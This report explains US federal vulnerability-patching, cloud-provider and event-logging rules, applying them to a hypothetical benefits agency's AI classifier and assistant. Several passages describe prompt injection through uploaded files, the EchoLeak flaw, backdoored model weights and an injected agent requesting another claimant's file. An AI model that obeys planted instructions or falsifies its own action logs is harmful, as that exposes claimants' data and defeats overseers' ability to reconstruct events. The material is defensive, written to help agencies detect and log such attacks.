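The deadline is three days if and only if three or more answers are yes. Otherwise, it depends on which answers are yes. A flaw on the KEV list has a 14-day deadline even if every other answer is no, while a flaw that would give total control can wait for the next upgrade if that is the only yes.

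Secondary accounts describe the three-day group differently. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, says in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that the group includes every listed flaw that gives total control, but the table allows 14 days if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) mentions the three-day deadline only for a flaw that meets all four conditions. An agency that relied on that description alone would miss four other combinations with the same deadline.

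The previous directive generally allowed two weeks for any recent flaw on the KEV list, however little damage it could do. The new table is meant to save effort on minor flaws so that staff can fix the worst ones faster. According to Tenable, CISA tested the table on the records of one large civilian agency. Only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, but the result suggests that the short deadlines won't overwhelm security staff.

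But the table rates each flaw separately, and attackers often combine them. An intruder might use one flaw to get a foothold on a clerk's computer and another, whose fix the agency has put off until next year's upgrade, to reach the claims store. CISA could also add flaws the agency has not yet fixed to the KEV list at any time, and an agency that has put off thousands of fixes may have to make several in a hurry.

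Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to resolve a flaw. Verizon's figures aren't limited to federal agencies, but they show that organizations normally take much longer than three days.

SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the old directive did not penalize agencies for missing a deadline. The new one contains no penalty either. CISA must report each year on agencies' progress to OMB, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, so a slow agency mainly risks embarrassment and difficult questions about its budget.

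### Dates and clocks

BOD 26-04 took effect in three phases. From 10 June 2026, agencies had to meet the due dates that CISA sets for flaws on the KEV list, report their progress, and let CISA scan their public systems. Many agencies had been blocking CISA's scanners, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

Agencies then had 60 days to update their procedures to cover flaws that are not on the list. FedRAMP (2026) gives this deadline as 7 August, although 60 days from 10 June is 9 August. The full table becomes compulsory after 180 days, on 7 December 2026. By then agencies must also keep a continuous record of which machines outsiders can reach.

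An agency's time to fix a flaw starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list or when the agency finds it on a machine and reports it to a government-wide dashboard, whichever comes first. CISA counts calendar days, so the fix for a flaw listed on Friday can be due on Monday.

For a flaw that isn't on the list, the time allowed for a fix runs from when the agency's own scan finds it. An agency that scans less often therefore gets a little extra time, though an earlier directive, BOD 23-01, limits this advantage by requiring scans at least every 14 days.

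### Forensic triage

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited it. For example, if the intruder used the flaw to create an administrator account, that account will still work after staff install the patch. The directive therefore requires forensic triage (a quick check for signs of a break-in) for the flaws most likely to have led to one.

CISA's guidance sets out a schedule that starts when the flaw joins the KEV list. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the steps:

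| Hours after listing | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Work out which systems have the flaw, call in the response team, and set up communications that an intruder can't read |
| 2 to 24 | Save evidence, starting with the contents of memory, and then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 | Begin to isolate the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24 to 48 | Look for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in, and data collected for theft |
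| 48 to 72 | Write a report and decide whether to investigate further |

Staff have to save a system's memory before they patch it because many patches require a restart, which wipes the memory. An intruder's tools may exist only in memory. On a model server, memory may also hold recent prompts and the temporary credentials that agents use, so the copy needs the same protection as the case files.

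IANS Research finds the requirement vague and expects most agencies to search their logs for known signs of the attack. This search is quick, but it will miss an intruder whose methods nobody has described yet. Triage is therefore an initial check, and a full hunt for a hidden intruder takes much longer.

### A flaw in the benefits agency's model server

Suppose a contractor opens the benefits agency's classifier server to the internet for a test and forgets to close it. On Monday 4 January 2027, a scan finds a flaw in the serving software, and staff report it to the dashboard that day. CISA has published ratings of the attack as automatable and giving total control, but the flaw isn't on the KEV list. The server's exposure and the two ratings make three yes answers, so the agency has until Thursday 7 January to fix the flaw.

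On Tuesday staff take the server off the internet. This is a valid measure under the directive, which allows the deadline to change when the facts change. The flaw moves to the 60-day group, so the agency has until 5 March.

On 20 January, CISA adds the flaw to the KEV list. The server is still off the internet, but a listed, automatable flaw that gives total control requires triage and has a three-day deadline even then. The directive is unclear about the exact date. Read literally, it counts the three days from 4 January, so the deadline would have passed before CISA listed the flaw. CISA presumably means 23 January, since its triage guidance counts from the listing.

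Taking a server off the internet gains more time for some flaws than for others. These are the deadlines for flaws that give total control:

| Flaw | While exposed | Once off the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable, not listed | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, listed | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| Not automatable, not listed | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Not automatable, listed | 3 days and triage | 14 days |

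The second row rightly allows no extra time, because an intruder already on a clerk's computer can reach the server from inside the agency, and an automated attack can spread from machine to machine without further help.

The table leaves a gap. The server was open to the internet until 5 January, so someone could have broken in before staff closed it off. The directive does not require triage for an unlisted flaw, so if CISA had never listed this one, nobody would have had to check for a break-in. An agency that finds a forgotten opening to the internet should check the server even if the table does not require it.

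Patching a model server also takes more testing than patching most software, because a new version may process numbers or text differently and change the classifier's results. The agency would want to repeat its comparison on 5,000 old claims, which it can do within three days only if it has prepared the test in advance.

### The PHP order of October 2026

An emergency in October, before the full table was compulsory, showed how the KEV list works in practice. It involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. gHale (2026) reported in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* that an attacker could use the flaws, known as "php2shell", to run commands on a web server without logging in.

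| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October | News of the flaws causes worldwide alarm |
| 21 October | CISA urges immediate patching but has seen no attacks |
| By 25 October | Several researchers work out how to exploit the flaws |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV list |
| 29 October | Deadline for civilian agencies |

Updated versions of PHP were available from the start, so agencies could comply by installing one. Nobody outside the government could say how much work this would take, because it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

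CISA would not describe the attacks it had seen. A spokesperson pointed Greig to the rules of the KEV list, under which an attempted attack counts as "active exploitation" even if it fails. At the time, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, had each announced a successful attack and then withdrawn the claim. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that by 27 October, CISA and outside researchers had confirmed that some attacks worked.

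Counting failed attempts can lead CISA to list a flaw that nobody can exploit. Hundreds of offices then lose a weekend to it, and they may respond more slowly the next time. Jones noted that the security community was already facing criticism because the attacks had been slow to appear. But if CISA waits for a confirmed break-in, someone has to be successfully attacked first, and the PHP attacks did turn out to be real.

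The full table might have produced an earlier deadline. If CISA had rated the PHP flaws as automatable and giving an attacker total control, an exposed web server would have had three yes answers even without a KEV listing. An agency that found the flaws on 21 October would have had to fix them by 24 October, two days before CISA listed them. The listing would only have added the triage for exposed servers, but it would have cut the deadline from 60 days to three for servers inside an agency's network.

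### FedRAMP's rules for cloud providers

The benefits agency can patch its own classifier's server, but only the provider can patch the machines that run the commercial language model. BOD 26-04 still makes the agency responsible for keeping a list of such provider-run systems and finding out whether their flaws have been fixed. IANS Research objects that this requirement defeats much of the purpose of certification. The directive reduces the burden by having agencies deal with certified services through FedRAMP's office, but agencies must contact the providers of uncertified services directly.

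In a June notice, FedRAMP said that it had confirmed with CISA that providers who follow its new vulnerability rules will meet the directive's requirements. The rules differ from the directive in a few ways:

- A provider has to evaluate whether an attacker is likely to be able to reach the flaw over the internet. FedRAMP considers this stricter than asking whether the machine is publicly exposed.
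- A provider must assume that an attack is automatable unless it has evidence to the contrary.
- A provider must fix KEV-listed flaws within the directive's deadlines unless it has valid technical reasons not to.
- A provider may be able to avoid a full fix by making a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically.

The assumption about automation could shorten a provider's deadline from 14 days to three when an unlisted flaw gives total control of an exposed server. The longer deadline applies only if the attack can't be automated. An agency relies on CISA's rating to decide this, but a provider with no evidence must use the shorter deadline. The reachability test could also cover the malformed image in a claimant's upload, since the image comes from the internet even if the server isn't directly connected to the internet. However, the exception for technical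 reasons gives providers some flexibility that the directive does not give agencies.

FedRAMP had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the start to 7 December 2026. It said the monthly scans most older services relied on were no longer enough.

A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 if it follows a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules after that date. The benefits agency's senior official would then have to decide whether examiners could keep using the model. The agency can prepare by asking the provider now whether it will need the grace period.

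### Cloud settings and unsupported devices

Many break-ins exploit overly permissive settings rather than software flaws. BOD 25-01, issued in December 2024, addresses such settings in cloud services. It requires civilian agencies to list the cloud accounts they manage, check them with CISA's assessment tools and apply CISA's mandatory settings, initially for Microsoft 365. One setting blocks outdated sign-in methods that don't support a second proof of identity. An AI assistant built into an office suite can search the email and files its user can access, so an intruder who steals the user's account can use the assistant to search them quickly.

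BOD 26-02, issued in February 2026, requires agencies to find edge devices that their manufacturers no longer patch and replace them in stages over about 18 months. Edge devices include the firewalls and routers that connect an agency to the internet. Without patches, any new flaw in them stays unfixed. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an old firewall can then reach a model server that the agency has kept off the internet.

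### Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities

Flaws in AI software can fit the directive easily. In 2026, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, to the KEV list, according to TheNote's *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog*. An agency that runs Langflow can answer the four questions and install a new version, as it would for a web server.

The directive is poorly suited to poisoned model weights. Suppose the benefits agency learns that the ready-made model behind its classifier contains a backdoor. The directive identifies vulnerabilities by CVE number, and a poisoned model usually has none. Without one, CISA would have published no ratings for the backdoor and could not add it to the KEV list, so no deadline would apply. There would also be no patch to install.

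The agency could still take the system out of service, which counts as remedying a vulnerability under the directive, and have examiners sort claims by hand. But nothing in the scheme requires the agency to do this by a certain date, or to warn the other agencies that had downloaded the same model.

Prompt injection falls between the two. In 2025, EchoLeak, an injection flaw that let an outsider extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The flaw involved one company's product, and Microsoft could block the route by which the data left, even though language models in general still follow planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so agencies had nothing to patch. They could learn from the CVE entry that the flaw had existed, which gave them a reason to check whether anyone had exploited it.

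EchoLeak suggests that an AI flaw fits the present system if it belongs to an identifiable product, someone can tell which versions have it, and the maker can change something to stop the attack. The general tendency of language models to follow instructions in their input does not meet these conditions, and a vulnerability number for it would apply to every AI assistant in the government.

It is less clear whether a poisoned model that thousands of people have downloaded should get a number. The argument for giving it one is that the model is an identifiable product and its users need a common name for the problem. Scanners could also use fingerprints of the weight file to find exact copies, as they already do with some malicious programs.

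Fine-tuning makes affected models hard to identify. The benefits agency's classifier started as a ready-made model, but its weights now have a different fingerprint, so a scanner would not recognize it. Some fine-tuned versions may have lost the backdoor while others have kept it, and a negative test doesn't prove that a version is free of it. An identifying number for the original model would still be useful if agencies recorded where their models came from, as NIST's January outline suggests under CM-02, because staff could then search the records for models derived from the poisoned one.

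Executive Order 14306, issued in June 2025, directed the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" in their existing vulnerability management processes by 1 November 2025. The directive covered tracking and reporting incidents, and sharing the technical signs that an attacker has compromised an AI system.

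The order did not define "software vulnerabilities" or "compromises." The first most naturally means flaws in code, such as the one in Langflow, while the second could include a poisoned model. The order applied to CISA through Homeland Security, but BOD 26-04, issued seven months after the deadline, has no category for AI flaws. It mentions AI as something attackers use.

The CVE system for numbering software flaws may change. In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database, its public collection of details about those flaws. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities.

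In the meantime, an agency can set its own deadlines for flaws that have no number by adding a rule for models to the written vulnerability policy that the directive already requires. The benefits agency might require examiners to start sorting claims by hand within three days if staff find credible evidence of a backdoor in the classifier, and to recheck the claims that the classifier labeled routine.

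## Event logging and continuous monitoring

After the benefits agency patches its model server, it still needs to know whether someone broke in before the patch. Any evidence is likely to be in the event logs, which record what happened on a system. A typical entry gives the time, account, machine and action, such as signing in, opening a file or changing a setting.

OMB memorandum M-26-14, which Vought signed on 22 May 2026, governs which logs civilian agencies keep and how they use them. CISA supplies the technical detail in its Logging Reference Architecture.

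### Why OMB replaced the 2021 rules

OMB wrote the previous memorandum, *M-21-31*, after the SolarWinds attack. It ranked logging requirements by how critical they were and rated agencies in four tiers, from EL0 to EL3. To reach EL3, an agency had to meet every requirement, including the least critical. According to the website PolicyRisk, this included keeping logs immediately searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18.

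The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that August's deadline for reaching the top logging tier, Federal News Network reported. Agencies told GAO that a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information had hindered their preparations for incidents. The logs had also become expensive to store, and agencies needed new tools to analyze them.

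GAO warned that the government's ability to detect and investigate attacks would be limited until agencies met all the logging requirements. OMB instead dropped the requirements, partly because agencies were keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use. OMB's reasoning is sound for agencies that lack the staff to search even one year of logs, since a second year would do them little good. But logs that an agency failed to use could still have been useful.

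### Two uses for logs

M-26-14 requires agencies to prioritize two objectives. One is continuous event monitoring, which means watching logs in real time to flag and respond to unusual activity. A security operations center, the team that watches an agency's systems for attacks, usually does this monitoring. The other is "threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics", which requires logs that let staff reconstruct an attack afterwards.

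Suppose an intruder takes over an account at a benefits agency in February and later uses it to copy the agency's classifier weights at three in the morning. Good monitoring alerts the security team within minutes, and good historical logs let investigators find out when the account was taken over and which files it has opened since.

A log can serve both purposes only if it arrives quickly and keeps enough detail. In *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, Zorz (2026) describes CISA's warning that an agency can connect a log source properly and still find it useless in an incident because the data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

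### The minimum requirements

OMB sets a baseline for every system the memorandum covers, including systems that contractors run for an agency:

- Analysts must be able to search retained logs immediately for at least six months, and retrieve them for at least a year. Retrieval can involve an extra step, such as moving data out of an archive.
- The agency's top-level security operations center must have ready access to the logs, though they can stay in separate places.
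- Every log must have accurate timestamps, synchronized to a traceable time source.
- The logs must support eleven purposes, from identifying who did something to generating automatic alerts.

The timestamp rule is important for working out why an AI assistant went wrong. If the clock on the vector index server runs 90 seconds fast, the logs could show the assistant requesting another claimant's file before it retrieved the document with the planted instructions. Investigators might then wrongly rule out the document as the cause.

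After a known or suspected break-in, an agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows.

### Maturity levels

OMB measures progress on five elements. A system is at Level 0 on an element if it doesn't meet the requirements for Level 1.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: share of the system's equipment in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
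| Coverage: share of inventoried equipment and software with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Alerts: share of baseline logging requirements they cover | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Protection | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit and regularly hashed | Also restricted to temporary access, with two approvals for retiring logs |

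The lowest element sets the overall rating:

system's level = min(inventory, coverage, alerts, retention, protection)

This is the reverse of the rule for impact levels, where the highest rating prevails. Suppose the benefits agency's system has 40 machines and the following results:

| Element | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 38 of 40 machines (95%), updated daily | 4 |
| Coverage | 35 of the 38 listed machines (92%) | 3 |
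| Alerts | 4 of 10 logging purposes (40%) | 1 |
| Retention | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | 4 |
| Protection | Encrypted in storage and in transit, regularly hashed | 3 |
| **Whole system** | | **1** |

The average is 3, but the system is at Level 1. Buying more storage would not help. Adding one alert for a fifth purpose, and reviewing the alerts periodically, would raise the system to Level 2. (The example gives each purpose equal weight and leaves out the eleventh, which is alerting itself. OMB doesn't explain how to calculate the percentage.)

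The rule prevents an agency from hiding a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. It also makes the rating a crude measure, because a system that lacks only one alert required for Level 2 gets the same rating as one that barely meets Level 1.

Another weakness is that OMB measures coverage against the inventory, which may itself be incomplete. The two shortfalls multiply:

share of all equipment with usable logs = inventory share × coverage share

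At Level 3, the share of machines with usable logs could be as low as 81% (0.9 × 0.9). At Level 1, it could be 35%. The machines without usable logs are also likely to be the ones people forget, such as the server on which staff fine-tuned the classifier.

### Six months or three

OMB's baseline requires agencies to keep six months of searchable logs, but maturity Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires only three months. An agency could therefore meet every maturity deadline and still fall short of the baseline.

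*CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a post from Swish, which sells logging assessments to agencies, advises designing for the baseline. This is the safer reading because OMB calls the baseline a minimum and nothing in the maturity table cancels it. However, M-26-14 sets no separate date for meeting the baseline. It only requires each agency to include the necessary steps in its logging plan, so an agency that meets the baseline late may not miss any formal deadline.

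### The deadlines

OMB gave CISA 90 days to publish the Logging Reference Architecture, and CISA (2026) released it on 20 August, the last day allowed. The agencies' deadlines run from that date.

| Days after release | Date | What agencies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 November 2026 | Submit a logging plan to OMB and CISA |
| 120 | 18 December 2026 | Reach Level 1 on every element |
| 180 | 16 February 2027 | Reach Level 2 on every element |
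| 320 | 6 July 2027 | Reach Level 3 on every element |

CISA itself gave the November date and supplied a template for the plan, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*.

Agencies had about two years to reach the top tier of the old rules, and most failed. They now have less than eleven months to reach Level 3. The new rules require less storage, which should help. But agencies also have to write alerts and adjust them regularly, which takes skilled staff that agencies told GAO they lacked.

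The deadlines could also change. CISA must review the architecture at least once a year. Whenever it notifies agencies of an update, they have 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. If CISA sent such a notice on 4 January 2027, the new deadline for Level 3 would be 4 May, two months before the original one. M-26-14 doesn't specify which deadline would apply.

### What the architecture covers

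CISA's architecture leaves the choice of products to agencies. An agency first decides what it would need to find out in an incident, then identifies the logs that would contain that information. According to Barmettler, the agency's logging plan should also define how quickly logs must arrive and how the agency will test that they are usable.

CISA cautions against using a security analysis platform as the only permanent storage for logs, because these platforms often shorten or rearrange entries when ingesting them. If the benefits agency's platform kept only the first 1,000 characters of each document that the assistant read, it would lose an instruction planted on page 40 of a medical file. The agency could avoid this by keeping the original entry in cheaper storage and sending the platform a copy.

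OMB asked CISA to cover AI only as a tool for monitoring and investigation. Zorz reports that the architecture treats an AI tool's output as "derived data", which can't replace the original record. An agency should be able to trace each output back to the entries it was based on. If an AI tool reviews 9,000 sign-ins and reports nothing unusual, the agency keeps all 9,000 entries in case the tool was wrong. People should also review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences, such as suspending an examiner's account.

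According to Barmettler, CISA went further and included the logging of AI systems themselves. Agencies should record:

- users' prompts and system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model)
- the model's outputs
- agents' decisions and actions
- the model's lineage, meaning where it came from and which version is running

The entries should have enough context for staff to tell normal use from an attempt to manipulate the model.

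Agencies must follow the architecture even though CISA calls it guidance, so an agency that leaves AI events out of its plan would at least need a good reason.

### What the benefits agency would log

M-26-14 does not list AI events, but its eleven purposes are broad enough to cover them. The following table applies those purposes to the hypothetical benefits agency, using examples that do not come from OMB.

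| OMB's purpose | What the benefits agency could log |
|---|---|
| Identify who performed an operation | The examiner, the agent and the claim number for every tool call (a request by the model to another program) |
| Trace network connections | Connections from the model and training servers, including those to the commercial model |
| Identify data that someone opened, changed or destroyed | Documents retrieved from the index, reads of the weights, and changes to training records or labels |
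| Identify changes in privileges | Any change that lets the agent open more than one claim, or lets the training account deploy a model |
| Identify changes to infrastructure | New model servers, and new tools connected to the assistant |
| Monitor warnings from security tools | Documents that the injection filter flagged, and outgoing messages that the network blocked |
| Look for known signs of an attack | Fingerprints of known poisoned models, and text from known injections |
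| Look for unusual activity | An examiner retrieving far more files than normal, or an account changing labels in bulk |
| Work out how much data an incident affected, and what kind | The claim numbers and types of document that the assistant retrieved |
| Work out how the attacker got in and moved around | The uploaded document behind an injection, and every tool call that followed |
| Generate automatic alerts | Alerts for each of the ten purposes above |

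These events differ greatly in how often they occur. The serving software reads the classifier's weights when it starts, and a backup program might read them once a night, so the agency can log every read and send an alert whenever any account other than those two opens the file. This would catch a thief who used a different account, but an intruder who took over the backup account could copy the weights during the usual run without triggering the alert. Connection records would be better evidence in that case, because the copy still has to leave the network.

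Retrievals are much more common, and most are harmless. They become useful when analysts can connect them to what the model did next. Suppose an examiner asks for a letter about claim A, and the case file contains a planted instruction to open claim B:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | The examiner asks for a letter about claim A |
| 10:02:01 | The sign-in service issues the agent a token for claim A |
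| 10:02:02 | The search software returns six passages, one of them from an uploaded medical file |
| 10:02:05 | The model asks the claims store for claim B |
| 10:02:05 | The claims store refuses, because the token covers only claim A |
| 10:02:09 | The model returns a normal-looking letter |

If the agency logged only the prompt and the answer, analysts would see an ordinary request and letter. *Why Your Application Logs Can't Reconstruct an AI Decision* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that a model's output depends on everything in its input, including retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The refused request is the best clue here. The attack failed, but the agency now knows to examine the medical file and search for similar files.

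Analysts can reconstruct the sequence of events in a request only if every program includes the same request number in its log entries. The programs around the model should write the log, because a hijacked agent could omit or falsify its own actions. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a fixed format that software can search and tamper-evident storage.

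### Logs from the commercial model

The agency's own software sits between the examiner and the commercial model, so it can record every prompt it sends and every answer it gets, but not what happens inside the provider's service. If one of the provider's employees read the agency's stored prompts, only the provider's logs would show it.

Federal agencies have also lacked access to logs in other cloud services. In 2024, CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a handful of agencies and later extended it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network. Until Microsoft made these logs available, even a well-staffed security team could not search them. CISA then published a playbook on using the logs to detect skilled attackers.

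Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know*, a legal commentary, predicts that M-26-14's requirements will reach cloud providers through contracts and FedRAMP packages. For a commercial service that the provider doesn't run on the government's behalf, the agency probably has to obtain these commitments itself. Before signing, the benefits agency could ask which administrator actions the provider logs, how long it keeps those logs and how quickly it would hand them over.

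### Prompt logs as a sensitive store

Suppose examiners request 2,000 letters a day on 250 days a year, and each log entry takes up 40 kilobytes, including the prompt, the retrieved passages and the finished letter. A year of entries would need

2,000 × 250 × 40 kB = 20 GB

which fits on a cheap memory stick. The storage costs that led OMB to drop the old rules are therefore a weak reason for this agency not to log prompts.

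Privacy is a much stronger reason. If each letter concerned a different person, the log would contain parts of 500,000 claimants' files, a quarter of the total. The agency may have limited its assistant to one claim for 15 minutes at a time, but an intruder who reached the log could read parts of all those files at once. The log therefore needs at least the same confidentiality rating as the case files. If it holds enough of the claims store, the agency should also consider whether the log is a high value asset.

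One solution is to log references instead of text. For each retrieved passage, the agency would record the document's number, version and hash, and investigators would use these to look up the document. This keeps most of the medical details out of the log. But an attacker who can delete or replace the document could destroy the evidence, so the agency would need to keep an untouched copy of everything that outsiders upload. The agency's raw copy of its data could be used for this if it included the documents.

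The agency could also make detailed logging optional. GitLab's *LLM logging*, a guide for the software company's developers, recommends using a function that records potentially sensitive details, such as prompts, only when a separate setting for expanded AI logging is on. This works well for finding bugs, because a developer can turn the setting on and repeat the problem. It is less suitable for security, because an agency that turns it on after an attack can't recover the prompts it didn't record.

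A third approach is to keep the full text but restrict who can read it. The security team would normally see entries with names, Social Security numbers and diagnoses masked, and would need a second person's approval to see the original. At Level 4, OMB expects agencies to grant access to logs only when someone needs it. The benefits agency has good reason to restrict access to prompt logs this way long before the rest of the system reaches Level 4.

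Masking also affects what the agency can share. If CISA or the FBI requests logs after a break-in, an unmasked file would give them claimants' medical details that they may not need. M-26-14 preserves legal restrictions on access and lets the agencies work out an arrangement that complies with them. Agreeing on one before an incident will be quicker than doing so during it.

### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

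An agency can't log events on a machine it doesn't know about. CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program gives agencies tools to find their equipment and monitor its condition. Hardware asset management tools list the devices on a network, and software asset management tools list the programs installed on them. OMB uses these inventories to calculate the first two elements of the maturity rating.

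CDM tools and event logs provide different information. The tools might show that a model server is running outdated software, while the logs might show that someone exploited it. FedScoop describes the CDM dashboard as a model for searching logs because it already lets analysts search data from almost 100 agencies without moving the data to one place.

It is unclear how well CDM inventories identify AI components. Hardware and software inventories in general would probably see only some of the benefits agency's system:

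| Component | Would an inventory list it? |
|---|---|
| Model server | Yes, as a device |
| Serving software | Probably, if the tool recognizes the program |
| Vector index | The database program, but probably not its contents |
| Classifier's weights | Probably not, because they are a data file |
| Training records | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Commercial model | Probably not, because it runs on the provider's machines |
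| Agent | Perhaps not, because it may be only a set of instructions and an account |

If this is right, the agency could reach 95% on both inventory and coverage without logging any reads of the weights, because the percentages count only equipment and software, and the weights are neither. The eleven purposes still cover the weights, since they include identifying any data that someone opens or changes. But an official who looked only at the percentages would not notice that logs of those reads were missing.

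The agency can fill the gap by keeping its own list of models, data sets, indexes and agents, recording the owner of each and the log that covers it. Much of this information should already be in the configuration records that NIST suggests for AI systems. The list would also help staff find accounts that belong to agents nobody uses anymore.

CISA may change what it offers. Three federal officials discussed CDM's future in September (Starks, *What's next for CISA's CDM program*, 2026). A month later, CISA set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). An agency that depends on CISA's tools for its inventory should plan in case those tools change before the July deadline.

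### How long to keep logs

The best argument for logging less is that people have to read the logs. Every new log source produces false alarms, and a team that spends its day dismissing them may miss a real attack. Irrelevant data can also slow an investigation. OMB addresses this by having agencies start with high value assets and high-impact systems and keep logs that have a clear use.

Security Boulevard argues that an organization that records signs of an attack and does nothing may be worse off in court than one that recorded nothing, so organizations shouldn't collect data without a plan for using it. This is a good reason for an agency to assign someone to answer alerts, but a poor reason to keep fewer logs, because FISMA requires the agency to protect its information whether or not it knows about a particular attack.

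The main objection to logging less is that nobody knows in advance which entries an investigation will need. Some intruders also stay hidden for more than a year. If an agency keeps logs for 12 months and finds an intruder 18 months after the break-in, it no longer has the logs from the first six months, including those of the break-in itself. It may then remove the intruder without learning how to keep the same person from returning.

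Under the old rules, an agency in the top tier would have kept logs for 30 months, long enough to cover the whole intrusion. Most agencies had not reached that tier by the deadline, so the practical loss is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, but the few that had can now delete records that could have helped them.

Data poisoning makes the problem worse. Suppose an insider changes 300 labels in January 2027, staff train a classifier on them in March, and a fraudster first uses the resulting backdoor in 2029. By then, a log kept for only the minimum period would no longer show who changed the labels. The agency should keep records of changes to training data for at least as long as it uses any model trained on that data.

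OMB's one-year period is only a minimum, so the agency can set different periods for different logs. For example:

| Log | Size | Sensitivity | Possible retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to training records and labels | Small | Moderate | The life of every model trained on them, plus a year |
| Reads of the weights, and changes in privileges | Small | Low | Five years |
| Sign-ins and tool calls, without the text | Medium | Moderate | 30 months |
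| Prompts, retrieved passages and letters | Small | High | One year |
| Network connections | Very large | Low | One year |

The agency could not delete the prompts after a month, even to protect claimants' privacy, because the one-year minimum applies to any logs it retains. It may have to keep any that are federal records for longer.

Long retention is useful only if an intruder can't erase the entries. Someone who takes over an administrator's account may be able to delete a machine's logs within minutes. An agency can protect small, important logs by sending each entry immediately to storage where even administrators can't change or delete it until the retention period ends.

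## Finding and removing persistent intruders

Storage that nobody can erase preserves the traces of a break-in, but someone still has to find them. Alerts go off only for activity that someone anticipated, and careful intruders avoid such activity. Threat hunting means searching systems for intruders who have not triggered an alert. Hunters mainly look for "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, often state-backed attackers who enter a network and keep hidden access for a long time.

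### How a persistent intruder behaves

A smash-and-grab thief breaks in, copies or locks whatever is within reach, and often demands a ransom within days. A persistent intruder may use the same methods on the first day, so defenders tell the two apart by what happens afterwards. A persistent intruder typically:

1. enters through a phishing email, an unpatched flaw or a supplier
2. steals passwords or sign-in tokens, so that later activity looks like an employee's
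3. moves from the first machine to more valuable ones
4. collects data slowly, through channels the agency normally uses
5. sets up several ways back in, and returns after staff close the first one they find

After a theft, an agency can fix the flaw the thief used and work out what was taken. But fixing the flaw does little to stop a persistent intruder, who can use stolen passwords to get in instead.

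These campaigns can last for years. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against federal agencies and key industries (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Traffic relayed through a home camera or router comes from an ordinary household address, so blocking suspicious foreign addresses won't stop it.

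### What an intruder would want from an AI platform

The benefits agency's platform would offer a foreign intelligence service several things worth staying for.

| Target | Use to the intruder | Why stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claims store and training data | Identities, incomes and disabilities of two million people | New records arrive every night |
| Classifier's weights | Private tests to find claims that escape closer review | The agency retrains, so a stolen copy goes out of date |
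| Prompt logs | Which cases examiners are working on, and what they doubt | Each day's prompts are new |
| A chance to alter the model | Control over which claims get a closer look | The change works only until someone notices it |

Altering the model is the hardest of these to catch with ordinary defences against theft, because nothing has to leave the network. The damage can also remain after the intruder is removed, if staff rebuild every server but then reload the classifier's altered weights. A fingerprint check would catch the altered weights, but not earlier data poisoning.

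### Roles in a federal intrusion

A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, made the FBI the lead agency for pursuing attackers and Homeland Security the lead for helping victims recover. In a serious case, the benefits agency would deal with several organizations at once.

| Organization | Main job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's security operations center | Spot the intruder, isolate machines and close accounts | Sees only the agency's own logs |
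| CISA | Hunt on civilian networks, help remove the intruder and warn other agencies | Has no such authority over national security systems |
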